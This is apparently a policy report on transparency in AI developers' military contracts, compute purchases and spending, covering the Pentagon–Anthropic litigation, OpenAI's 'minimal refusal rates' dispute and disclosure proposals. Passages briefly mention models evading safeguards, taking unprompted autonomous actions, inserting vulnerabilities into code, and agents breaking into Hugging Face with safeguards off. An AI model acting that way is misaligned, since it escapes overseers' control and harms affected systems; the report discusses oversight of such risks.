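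Later versions of the agreements added new deliverables, which the government blacked out on grounds of military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. An OpenAI amendment dated February 27, 2026 provides for company engineers to work alongside military staff, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations. The amendment also has a section headed "System Oversight", which the government redacted entirely. The Intercept found no such section in the documents it had received for Google and xAI, but it was still waiting for those companies' classified-network agreements, which may contain oversight terms.

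### The "minimal refusal rates" document

The most contested pages are in a version of OpenAI's agreement labelled P00003, where the deliverables include testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models". The document defines these as models designed for national security that have "minimal refusal rates". Biddle reports that it does not explain which requests the Pentagon wanted the models to accept. Khlaaf thinks the phrase probably means few or no safeguards. It could instead mean that the models should answer legitimate military questions that a model trained for the public may refuse, but the document does not limit the phrase to those.

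Several facts suggest that this was the signed text. The Intercept had asked the Pentagon only for final, executed documents, not drafts. No page was marked as a draft. A separate document signed by both sides on February 6, 2026, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded P00003. The Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon also confirmed this at first.

The lawyer withdrew the confirmation after the site's reporters contacted OpenAI. A Pentagon official, Trevor Tiedeman, suggested the page might be a draft, promised a full account of the mistake, and then stopped replying. Days later the lawyer wrote that the document "was not the final version" and that the correct one would follow, but gave no definite date.

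The two denials differ in scope. OpenAI says it has never agreed to such language, and that the Pentagon proposed the wording in a draft and removed it when OpenAI objected. The Pentagon's spokesman said only that the phrase does not appear in any *active* contract with OpenAI. That would be true even if the February 6 version had contained it, provided the February 27 amendment replaced it. OpenAI's denial is more informative because the signed February 6 text could prove it false, but the Pentagon decides when that text is released.

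Even by OpenAI's account, the Pentagon asked a developer for models that would rarely refuse. It is still unclear what the parties agreed to instead. The February 27 amendment keeps the heading about testing and refining mission models, but the government redacted everything under it. The dispute seems to have gone no further. When Biddle's report appeared, neither the Pentagon nor OpenAI had released the version they say is correct.

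### How a court case exposed Anthropic's terms

The best public account of any developer's military terms comes from litigation between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's usage policy for military customers was looser than its commercial policy. For example, it allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning weapons that kill without human control.

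In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law had not anticipated what AI makes possible in surveillance. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and its partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused, and on February 27 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, while Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with it.

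Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and the courts reached opposite results. On August 27 Judge Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. She also held that one of the two statutes, which concerns sabotage or subversion by an adversary, did not cover the company's conduct. The government planned to appeal, according to *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation* (Stanciuc, 2026).

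On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the designation under the second statute by two votes to one. That law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority counted training Claude to refuse certain tasks as manipulation, even without bad intent. The majority also held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its public advocacy. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson wrote that under this reading a contractor must accept the Defense Secretary's demands or risk designation as a national security threat, as MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports.

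The exclusion upheld in Washington remains in force despite Anthropic's victory in California. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the court had not decided by November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

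The case put the two sides' emails, their draft clauses and the contents of the usage policy into the public record. No disclosure rule required this. The material became public because of the parties' dispute, and there is no comparable record for developers that reached agreement with the Pentagon.

The two courts also described Anthropic's control over its model differently. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the military usage policy was purely contractual, and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. The majority in Washington said that Anthropic was "willing and able" to enforce its restrictions through training. These descriptions are partly compatible, because a developer can train a model to refuse a task before delivery and still have no control afterwards. The contract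 would not show how often the military's version of Claude actually refuses, which would have to be tested.

The dispute also complicates the idea that publicity deters unsafe conduct. Publicity works as a deterrent only if it harms a developer more when it takes risks than when it is careful. Here Anthropic publicly defended two restrictions and lost its government business, while OpenAI signed for classified use on the day Anthropic's deadline expired. If developers had to publish their usage limits, the government would see them too and might punish the developers with the strictest ones.

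### The classified-network agreements of May 2026

In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight technology companies to use their AI on its classified networks. The Los Angeles Times' *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon* lists Google, Nvidia, SpaceX, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and the start-up Reflection. The Pentagon did not disclose how much it would pay each company, and an official said some formal contracts had not been written yet. OpenAI said the announcement referred to the deal it had already made that year.

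The only term the Pentagon made public was "lawful operational use". Emil Michael, the under-secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, told CNBC that safeguards were negotiable and that the companies had different views on them. The terms may well vary between developers, but the public cannot compare them. According to an unnamed source, Nvidia's deal covers its Nemotron models and requires their use to be consistent with civil liberties and constitutional rights, but nobody has published the wording.

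### Standard clauses and the British approach

Standard terms can become public without a lawsuit. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered, in a public memorandum, that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause. GSA drafted its own clause for civilian agencies in early 2026. The first draft would have let the government use a contractor's AI for any lawful purpose and barred systems from refusing work because of the supplier's policies. After industry objected, GSA revised the clause and published it as a proposed rule in June.

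GSA had received more than 75 comments by the August deadline. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, a data-analysis contractor, asked GSA to withdraw the rule, and that Nvidia said the rule would shut out open models, whose publishers may have no relationship with the government. A trade coalition said that contractors cannot guarantee a model's neutrality or provide all the detail the clause requires about a system's intermediate steps. Companies, researchers and the public could read and criticise the terms before they took effect, which nobody outside the negotiations could do with the Pentagon's agreements. However, a standard clause would not show which contractors had negotiated exceptions.

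British law goes further, and under the Procurement Act 2023, in force since February 2025, a public body must generally publish a copy of any contract worth more than £5 million within 90 days of signing it. The body may withhold trade secrets, or other commercial information whose publication would probably harm someone's business, if there is an overriding public interest in withholding them. This test is closer to the American one before 2019 than to the one that replaced it.

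The British rule would not necessarily have exposed agreements like the Pentagon's, because the Act allows redactions for national security and exempts some defence, intelligence and research contracts. The rule would most affect civilian purchases, such as a health service or tax authority buying a chatbot, where the public body would have to publish the contract text without waiting for a request.

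### What the amount would show, and what only the text would

Requiring developers to publish the value of their Pentagon agreements in July 2025 would have given readers almost no new information. All four agreements had the same ceiling, with about $2 million committed to each. Seven months later, one of the four developers was banned from government work and another was on the classified networks, but the published figures would have shown no difference between them.

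Readers could better judge how much a developer depends on the government if they knew the contract amounts. Anthropic's agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, about 2 percent of what the company spent on compute in the first half of 2026, so it could afford to lose the agreement. The designation threatened much more because it also drove away other customers. Anthropic told the court in Washington that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. A developer that earned a quarter of its revenue from the Pentagon would find it much harder to refuse a clause it considered dangerous. With a total for each developer, readers could see which ones were in that position. The May agreements were announced without amounts, so readers cannot use them to make this judgment.

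Readers could learn only from the contract's text whether a developer had accepted such a clause. OpenAI says its agreement bars mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, but Biddle reports that the wording ultimately allows any use the government considers lawful. To settle that, a reader would need to know whether the prohibitions bind the Pentagon or only restate existing law, who can suspend the system under the "System Oversight" section, and how often a mission model may refuse.

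## The case for publishing contracts, compute purchases and spending

OpenAI and its critics disagree about what its Pentagon contract allows, and outsiders can't tell who is right because they can't read the signed text. Supporters of publication think such disputes will recur until the law changes. They argue that outsiders cannot check developers' promises, that contracts and compute purchases show priorities that public statements do not, that some readers can act on this evidence, that developers care what those readers think, and that developers will not publish enough voluntarily. Few of these supporters want contracts, compute purchases and spending all made public.

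### Who wants what published

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) make the broadest requests in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, asking developers about contracts, compute and cost. They use 100 indicators to score what companies choose to publish. The indicators are not a draft law, but the researchers do not expect market forces to improve disclosure on many of the most opaque topics, and they suggest that lawmakers consider stepping in.

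Rishi Bommasani, one of the index's leaders, was also a lead writer of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). California's governor, Gavin Newsom, requested the expert report in September 2024, the month he vetoed an earlier AI safety bill. The report sets out principles for legislators without endorsing or opposing any particular bill.

The AI Disclosures Project, which the publisher Tim O'Reilly and the economist Ilan Strauss run at the Social Science Research Council, would rely on securities law for disclosure. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding a section on AI to the 10-K, a listed company's annual report to investors. It also proposes that companies report serious AI incidents in an 8-K, the notice due within four business days of a major event.

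Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, focuses on safety rules and uses compute spending as a test of which developers to regulate. Its *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes that a federal regulator set minimum standards for the safety frameworks that developers publish. In a letter about White House policy, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) suggested covering developers that had spent at least $100 million on training compute in the past year or earned at least $500 million a year from AI. The group also supports H.R. 8094, the House bill under which the Federal Trade Commission would decide what developers must publish about training and testing, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026).

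Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology helped The Intercept sue for the Pentagon contracts. It has also filed a brief defending a California law on training data against a challenge by xAI (Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, *xAI LLC v. Bonta*, 2026).

| Holder | Contracts, compute or spending | Other information |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency index (Wan and colleagues) | The five largest government contracts for use of the model; the supplier, type and amount of compute used to build it; how the developer divided compute among teams; the cost of building the model | Training data, risk tests, usage, policies |
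| California report (Bommasani and colleagues) | None of the three | How developers obtain data; safety and security practices; testing before release; effects after release |
| AI Disclosures Project (Strauss and colleagues) | Dependence on outside suppliers, such as a single cloud company; full accounts from large private companies | AI governance and serious incidents |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Compute spending, as a test of which developers to cover | Safety frameworks; facts about training and testing |
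| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology | How the Pentagon uses the models, and under what limits | A summary of training data |

Their reasons differ as well. Strauss and O'Reilly (2025), in *AI Isn’t a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure*, think the idea of a runaway superintelligence has no place in company filings. They want companies to disclose the risks that come from competition for profit and market share. Wan and colleagues want the cost of models published mainly so that people can judge whether AI companies will recover their spending. Someone who fears a catastrophe could support both requests, but both teams were mostly thinking about markets.

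### Outsiders cannot check the promises

Developers can withdraw their safety promises. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* accuses all three leading developers of abandoning or sidestepping safety commitments within two years, when no outside standard could prevent it.

Outsiders can see when a developer weakens a published commitment. Until 2024, OpenAI's terms of service banned "military and warfare" use, and The Intercept noticed when the ban disappeared. Google dropped a similar restriction a year later. The limits that now apply to military use are in negotiated contracts, so a developer could loosen them without the public knowing.

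Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military AI at the University of Cambridge, thinks the released contracts already cast doubt on what developers say. She points out that Anthropic and OpenAI claimed firm limits on autonomous weapons long after they had signed agreements naming "autonomous systems" as an area of work. The phrase is broad enough to cover unarmed drones, so it doesn't prove that either company broke its word, but the full text of the agreements might show whether either did.

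Bommasani and colleagues make the same argument using examples from older industries. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful while they paid for public statements stressing doubt. Exxon's scientists predicted global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy while the company called such projections speculative. The California report doesn't attribute the same motives to AI developers. Exxon and the tobacco companies were mainly hiding research findings, so the comparison is a better argument for publishing internal risk assessments than for publishing purchases. Spending records would, however, have shown that tobacco companies funded the organisations that kept calling for more studies.

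### What money shows that statements do not

A company can easily say that it takes safety seriously, but its use of compute shows what it was willing to give up, because a chip that is running safety tests can't train the next model at the same time. OpenAI's pledge of 20 percent of its compute to safety research was unusual because it included a number, though outsiders had no figures to check it against.

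Two companies have shown what published costs could look like. IBM reported to the index that its Granite 3 8B model cost about $10 million. It spent $4 million on processing data, $2 million on experiments to choose training settings, $2 million on the final pre-training run, and $2 million on later training and experiments. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, put the cost of its model at $7 million to $8 million, including about $6 million for compute. IBM's figures show that the final run took only a fifth of the total, but they don't list safety separately. A rule requiring developers to publish costs would reveal their safety priorities only if it also specified the spending categories.

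Contracts can also show more than announcements. When the Pentagon made its awards in 2025, Google spoke of addressing defence challenges and spreading the use of AI agents. The contract documents show that Google would also brief the Pentagon on adversaries' AI methods and lead seminars on responsible use of AI. Publication would not always embarrass developers, since the seminars reflect well on Google.

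### Readers who can act, and whether developers care

Bommasani and colleagues argue that policy should often favour public disclosure, because governments have limited resources and citizens, journalists, academics and campaign groups are often the first to identify harm from a technology. However, business customers are better placed to penalise a developer for that harm, because they choose between suppliers and sign large contracts.

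The index offers some evidence that developers respond to such customers. In 2025, companies that sold mainly to businesses scored more than twice as high, on average, as those that served both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that a company building a product on someone else's model wants details because it takes on the model's risks, while a consumer can do little with that information. The comparison includes only four business-focused companies, and one of them, Amazon, scored slightly below the overall average.

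Developers also responded to the scoring. After the researchers sent 13 companies their provisional scores, the companies clarified or corrected an average of 19 answers each, and their scores rose by almost 10 points. But 10 of the 23 developers they approached did not take part, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia.

Investors can react fastest. Strauss and colleagues argue that securities disclosure disciplines companies because well-run ones can raise money more cheaply. They also note that OpenAI's deals with AMD, Shopify and Etsy sent those companies' shares up sharply, so investors do react to a private developer's contracts. But those investors were rewarding the prospect of more business, which doesn't show whether they would penalise a developer for testing its models too little.

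Bommasani and colleagues expect a "race to the top" once outsiders can compare and verify safety practices, because a developer that falls short would stand out and attract scrutiny. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation makes the same argument for H.R. 8094. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), a civil liberties group, agrees that transparency can push companies to develop AI more responsibly. These arguments are about safety practices, which readers can judge more easily than spending on compute.

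### Why developers will not volunteer the figures

There is a well-known economic argument that a disclosure mandate is unnecessary. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, showed that under certain conditions buyers should treat a seller's silence as bad news, so every seller will disclose.

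Suppose developers' care over safety is spread evenly on a scale from 0 to 100, each developer can prove its score at no cost, and customers pay according to the score they expect. If every developer is silent, customers assume the average, 50. Every developer above 50 then gains by publishing its score. Customers now know the silent ones are between 0 and 50, so they assume 25, and developers between 25 and 50 publish too. The next assumption is 12.5, and so on, until only a developer with a score of 0 has nothing to gain by publishing. Economists call this unravelling.

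Unravelling stops partway if disclosure is costly. Suppose publication costs a developer the equivalent of *c* points because rivals use what they learn. If every developer below some threshold *t* stays silent, customers assume *t*/2 for all of them. A developer exactly at the threshold is indifferent, so

*t* − *c* = *t*/2, which gives *t* = 2*c*.

With a disclosure cost of 20 points, every developer below 40 stays silent, and customers cannot tell a developer at 39 from one at 2. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Verrecchia, 1983) gives a general version of this result.

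AI developers say that disclosure would do them serious harm. In its response to the index, Google said that figures for training compute, combined with other facts about a model, could reveal its methods to competitors and help attackers reverse-engineer it. Anthropic called the information proprietary for 27 of the 100 indicators. Even if the companies exaggerate, outsiders can't tell by how much, so they can't be confident that a company's silence hides bad news.

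Developers also can't always prove that they have behaved well. They decide for themselves what counts as safety compute, and the government can withhold the text of a military contract. A developer that negotiated strict limits on military use might therefore be unable to prove it.

Unravelling also requires readers to agree on what good news is. A large Pentagon contract may please an investor and alarm an engineer. A huge compute commitment could signal commercial success or reckless borrowing. If readers rank developers differently, no developer is the agreed best one to disclose first and start the process.

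Finally, enough readers have to notice silence and penalise it. Anthropic scored nothing on compute in the 2025 index, not even the point for naming its supplier, yet demand for its models in 2026 exceeded the compute it had under contract. One of the conditions does hold. Readers know that a silent company has the information, because a developer knows what it has bought and signed.

Wan and colleagues found several developers disclosing less than before, whereas developers would disclose more each year if unravelling were under way. OpenAI named Microsoft's cloud as its compute supplier in 2024 but named no supplier in 2025. In 2024 Meta disclosed how many chips it had used for training, but in 2025 it disclosed only their type and total running time. AI21 Labs, one of the highest scorers, stopped publishing its training compute.

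Listed companies also disclose information selectively. Strauss and colleagues collected 7,856 Form 8-K filings about AI from November 2022 to September 2025 and used a language model to classify their tone. About two-thirds were positive, and few dealt with safety or risk.

Anthropic's share listing shows that a legal duty can make a company disclose more. Anthropic did not earn the point for naming its compute supplier in 2025, but in 2026 it published its main suppliers, the amounts and its exit rights because securities law required it. But Anthropic chose to list. Before 2012, a company with 500 shareholders of record had to start reporting publicly, and Strauss and colleagues say this rule forced Google and Facebook to list.

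The JOBS Act of 2012 raised the limit to 2,000 shareholders, or 500 who lack the income or wealth to count as "accredited" investors, and excluded employees paid in shares from the count. An investment vehicle that pools many people's money counts as one shareholder. Strauss and colleagues would count each investor in the vehicle and narrow the exemption for employees. They would also require a company to report publicly once it had raised, for example, $1 billion in private sales. This rule would almost certainly cover OpenAI, which has put off its listing.

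Securities law is less useful for revealing military work, because it generally requires companies to disclose only what is material, meaning what a reasonable investor would probably consider important. Anthropic's $895 billion of compute commitments easily meet that test. A $200 million Pentagon agreement might not at a company that spends billions of dollars every quarter, even if its terms matter a great deal for safety.

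### Getting the figures into routine decisions

Publishing figures has an effect only if someone uses them to make decisions. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) distinguishes general right-to-know laws like FOIA from "targeted transparency", in which the government makes particular organisations publish particular facts, in a standard form, to reduce a particular risk. It argues that such a rule works only when both readers and disclosing firms routinely use the information in their decisions. Readers need the information when and where they make their choice, in a form they can understand and compare, and they need a real alternative. The firm then has to notice that readers' choices have changed and take this into account in its management. The restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles County meet these conditions.

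Investors already have a routine for responding to compute commitments. Analysts update their forecasts every quarter, and executives watch the share price. This pressure would discipline a developer that was borrowing too much, but its effect on safety would depend on whether investors thought unsafe conduct would cost them money.

Contract terms could influence business customers choosing a supplier, engineers choosing an employer and members of Congress setting the defence budget. They all make these decisions at fairly predictable times, so a rule could schedule publication around them. A person choosing a chatbot is much less likely to look up its developer's Pentagon contract.

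Compute allocation is the hardest to fit into this theory, because hardly anyone regularly makes decisions that depend on how much compute a developer gives to safety research. Safety researchers looking for a job might use the figure, and so might insurers if they began to price the risk of AI accidents. If the theory is right, a short list of comparable figures would be more useful than a large release of documents. Strauss and colleagues similarly ask for machine-readable labels that would let analysts compare companies.

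### Whether anyone would read them

Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2011), in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, argue that mandatory disclosure rules usually fail, and they extend the argument in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014). A rule works only if lawmakers choose the right facts, companies present them well, and readers find, understand and use them, which they argue seldom all happens. Readers face too many forms, and the forms are too long, so they sensibly ignore most of them. Lawmakers keep passing these rules anyway because they cost the government little and offend few people. When a rule fails, lawmakers usually respond by requiring more disclosure.

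There are signs of this in AI. Strauss and colleagues cite an analysis showing that 56 percent of Fortune 500 companies listed AI as a risk in their 2024 annual reports, and an academic study that found such statements mostly superficial. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), co-written by index researchers Bommasani and Klyman, also argues that current rules on training data often miss their aims because policymakers pay too little attention to research on effective disclosure.

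Supporters also concede that disclosure is not enough. Bommasani and colleagues call transparency necessary but want independent checks on what companies claim. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation accepts that transparency may be too slow to protect the public from unexpected dangers and also asks for emergency powers.

The best reply to Ben-Shahar and Schneider is that journalists, analysts, unions and campaign groups can read contracts and accounts on the public's behalf. Many of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's examples, by contrast, involve individuals facing an unfamiliar decision, such as a patient with a consent form or a borrower with a mortgage. The Intercept's reporters went through more than 400 pages of Pentagon paperwork, and Tom's Hardware added up Anthropic's compute contracts before the company gave a total. The actors'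 union SAG-AFTRA has endorsed H.R. 8094, and it could use disclosures about training data when it bargains over AI.

These intermediaries need some leverage. Since 1975, American banks have had to publish where they make mortgage loans. Few borrowers look at the data, but community groups used it to challenge banks that were seeking regulators' approval for mergers, and some banks agreed to lend more in neglected areas. The groups had leverage because they could delay the mergers. A journalist who finds a troubling clause in an AI contract can only publish it and hope that customers, staff or politicians respond.

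Someone also has to pay people to read the disclosures. Banks and funds employ analysts to study a developer's finances, but few organisations have staff who study the same figures for signs of danger. The 2025 index took its team a year. AI may reduce that work. Wan and colleagues had an AI agent search for public information about six companies alongside their human experts. On average, it found more than the experts on 13 indicators per company and less on 8. It did best where facts were scattered across many pages, and worst on the resources used to build models, including compute, where it had to read a few long documents closely. It also returned material that only an expert could recognise as irrelevant.

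## The case for reporting to regulators, or disclosing safety practices instead

Compiling the 2025 transparency index took its team a year. A regulator could do similar work with permanent staff and the power to demand documents. Some supporters of oversight therefore want developers to report compute and other sensitive figures to a government body in confidence. Others think these figures matter less than how developers test, restrict and monitor their models, and want developers to publish that instead. Many recent proposals combine confidential reporting with public disclosure of safety practices.

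### Compute reporting under Executive Order 14110

The United States briefly had a compute-reporting duty under President Joe Biden. His Executive Order 14110, signed on October 30, 2023, relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry for national defence. The order told the Commerce Department to collect reports from any company developing or planning to develop a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies had to report their training plans, the results of safety tests, and how they protected model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.

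A second duty, closer to disclosing compute purchases, required anyone who acquired, built or held a large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. The threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second in one data centre. At that speed, a cluster could reach the 10²⁶-operation training threshold in a million seconds, or about 12 days. Because the duty applied to the cluster itself, the government could learn of the capacity before a model was trained on it. Neither duty covered prices, total spending or government contracts.

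In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, proposed a rule to make the reports routine. Each quarter, a company would tell BIS about any covered training run or cluster purchase that it had carried out or planned for the next six months. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. BIS expected the rule to cover at most 15 companies. The Defense Production Act bars officials from publishing information that a company supplied in confidence, unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defence.

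President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, and BIS never finalized the rule. One weakness of confidential reporting by executive order is that a new president can end it in a day. Another is that the public never saw the reports, so nobody outside the government can tell whether they led any developer to behave differently.

### The European Union's approach

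The European Union put its reporting duties in legislation, which is harder to undo. Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has used, or will use, more than 10²⁵ operations in training, a tenth of the American threshold. The Commission must publish a list of the models it classes as posing systemic risk, so the public can learn a model's classification without learning how much compute it used.

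Since August 2025, developers have also had to keep technical documentation on each general-purpose model, including the compute used to train it, the training time and the energy consumed. They must give this to the Commission's AI Office or to national authorities on request, and officials must protect any trade secrets in it. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with revenue of $20 billion, that would be $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation under California's SB 53.

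A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes how to comply. Its documentation form lists who may receive each item, and only authorities may receive training compute. As Charnock and colleagues note, the Code also requires developers to report how they have used a model internally, including to develop or oversee other models, and to report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

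The Commission can therefore learn what resources were used to train a particular model. It does not routinely receive a developer's compute commitments, or information on how the developer divides its compute among safety research, capability research and customers. A developer could comply fully while cutting its safety team's share of chips to zero.

### S. 5601 and reports to the Pentagon

A US Senate bill would make reporting a condition of selling AI to the military. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, introduced S. 5601, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, on September 29, 2026. According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026), it would cover a company that meets two tests:

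- It has, or is seeking, Pentagon contracts for AI worth at least $100 million in total.
- It spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over the previous three years, counting affiliated companies, or it uses a model from a company that did.

The first test could be harder to apply than it looks. If officials counted the money committed under an agreement instead of its ceiling, a developer with only one of the 2025 prototype agreements would fall far short of $100 million.

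Covered companies would report their security practices and any espionage, theft or sabotage affecting their models. They would also report past cases in which models evaded safeguards or took unprompted autonomous actions (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). They would have to certify at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate. They would have 72 hours to report an incident posing an acute national security risk, and seven days to report a worrying behaviour or vulnerability after finding it to be material. After receiving an incident report, the defence secretary would have seven days to inform the House and Senate armed services committees.

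S. 5601 uses research spending only to decide who must report. It concerns the security of the Pentagon's suppliers, and Banks told Vincent that adversaries are working to steal American technology. Gillibrand gave a broader reason, saying that the Pentagon was moving towards deploying very powerful AI without sensible safeguards. The bill is in committee and will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

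Senator Mark Warner's July 2026 package of bills would give some information to the public and some to the government. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) describes two of the bills. One would give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to the most capable models at least 21 days before release. The other would make data centres with a power demand of 25 megawatts or more disclose their electricity and water use, which the government would publish every year. It would also override confidentiality clauses that prevented this disclosure. Researchers who estimate compute from power use could then start from official annual figures, though a data centre's total would not show which developer's models ran there.

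### Publishing conduct instead of money

Two developers could buy the same number of chips, yet one might have an engineer check every change that an AI system makes to its training code while nobody checks such changes at the other. Readers couldn't tell from the compute purchases which developer was taking the greater risk. They would need to know about the checking, which is an argument for disclosing safety practices.

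Charnock and colleagues apply this reasoning to models that developers use on their own research, code and infrastructure. They chose this focus because such use already carries risks, such as a misaligned model inserting vulnerabilities into code, and outsiders see little of it. Their framework of April 2026 has 15 questions in four groups:

| Group | Examples of what a developer would disclose |
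|---|---|
| Capabilities | How far internal models exceed public ones; the share of internal computing that runs on them |
| Usage | Their tasks; how long they work without human steering; the share of changes to the training process that an expert reviews |
| Safety measures | Monitoring; attempts to defeat the safeguards; results of tests for misalignment |
| Governance | Prohibited uses; who has access; planned responses to worrying behaviour |

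Only one of the researchers' 15 questions concerns compute, and it isn't among the four they would prioritize. Those four cover which worrying behaviours a developer watches for and how it would respond, how far internal models exceed public ones, what safeguards apply to them, and how much of the training process a human expert reviews. The researchers chose these four because they would be useful to outsiders and easy for companies to answer. They propose a new report every 90 days, or sooner if a developer's internal use changes significantly.

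Readers can interpret some of these answers without much expertise. For example, Anthropic disclosed that it set aside 24 hours to stress-test Claude Mythos Preview for misaligned behaviour before employees could use it widely. Readers can debate whether that is long enough, which they could not do from a quarterly chip bill.

The framework covers models that do sensitive work inside a company, so it might still miss a model that is only the subject of a test. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face while safeguards were off may have been in that position. The answers are also hard to verify. Charnock and colleagues think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because others can later compare a published statement with the facts. But that requires the facts to come out, and much of what happens inside a company never becomes public. They also see a risk that developers could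 excuse their own weak governance by pointing to a rival's, though they consider most such risks manageable or unlikely to matter much.

Outside evaluators could check some of the answers. In 2026 METR assessed the risks of internal use at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google together, after they let it examine their strongest in-house models. But the companies took part voluntarily, and a developer with something to hide could decline a future assessment.

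### Reporting on AI that builds AI

Proposals for confidential reporting and for disclosing conduct overlap most on developers' growing use of AI to do AI research. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that the evidence on this trend depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. Existing transparency laws do not focus on it.

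In August 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation published a blueprint that outlined a reporting system for automated AI research. The system borrows from securities law. Developers would file a confidential report every quarter, and another notice within four business days of any major change in how far they had automated their research. In October the group followed with a framework devoted to the subject, which *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes as giving Washington a closer look at AI's role in developing new models.

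In each quarterly report, a developer would state what share of its compute it used for autonomous AI work in each of four categories, and what share of that work's output a human examined. The developer's own estimates, such as the number of researcher hours an AI system replaces, would only supplement these figures. Americans for Responsible Innovation would leave the measurement rules to a regulator, which could inspect a developer's internal records. This would make the compute figures less dependent on the developer's own labels, though staff would still have to decide what counted as autonomous.

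The public would see summaries from only the category covering safety, evaluation and oversight. The group considers this information less commercially sensitive than the rest and more useful to the public. The government would also publish an annual report with combined figures, which would show the industry's direction without revealing any one company's. Developers would face penalties for knowingly lying, but not merely for making a truthful disclosure. Protecting truthful disclosures addresses the worry that reporting duties discourage companies from looking for their own faults.

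In August 2026, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, recommended that companies publicly share information on trends and risks in automated research, and that Congress require transparency about how they manage those risks. A House bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would instead have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) track how AI systems develop later models, according to Rep. Whitesides's office.

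### The dispute over perplexity

Any of these systems needs a way to decide when a model is powerful enough for stricter rules, and most use training compute. Americans for Responsible Innovation concedes that this is an imperfect measure, because better methods may let developers match today's leading models with less compute. On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity as the measure.

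Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If the tokens that actually came next had probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

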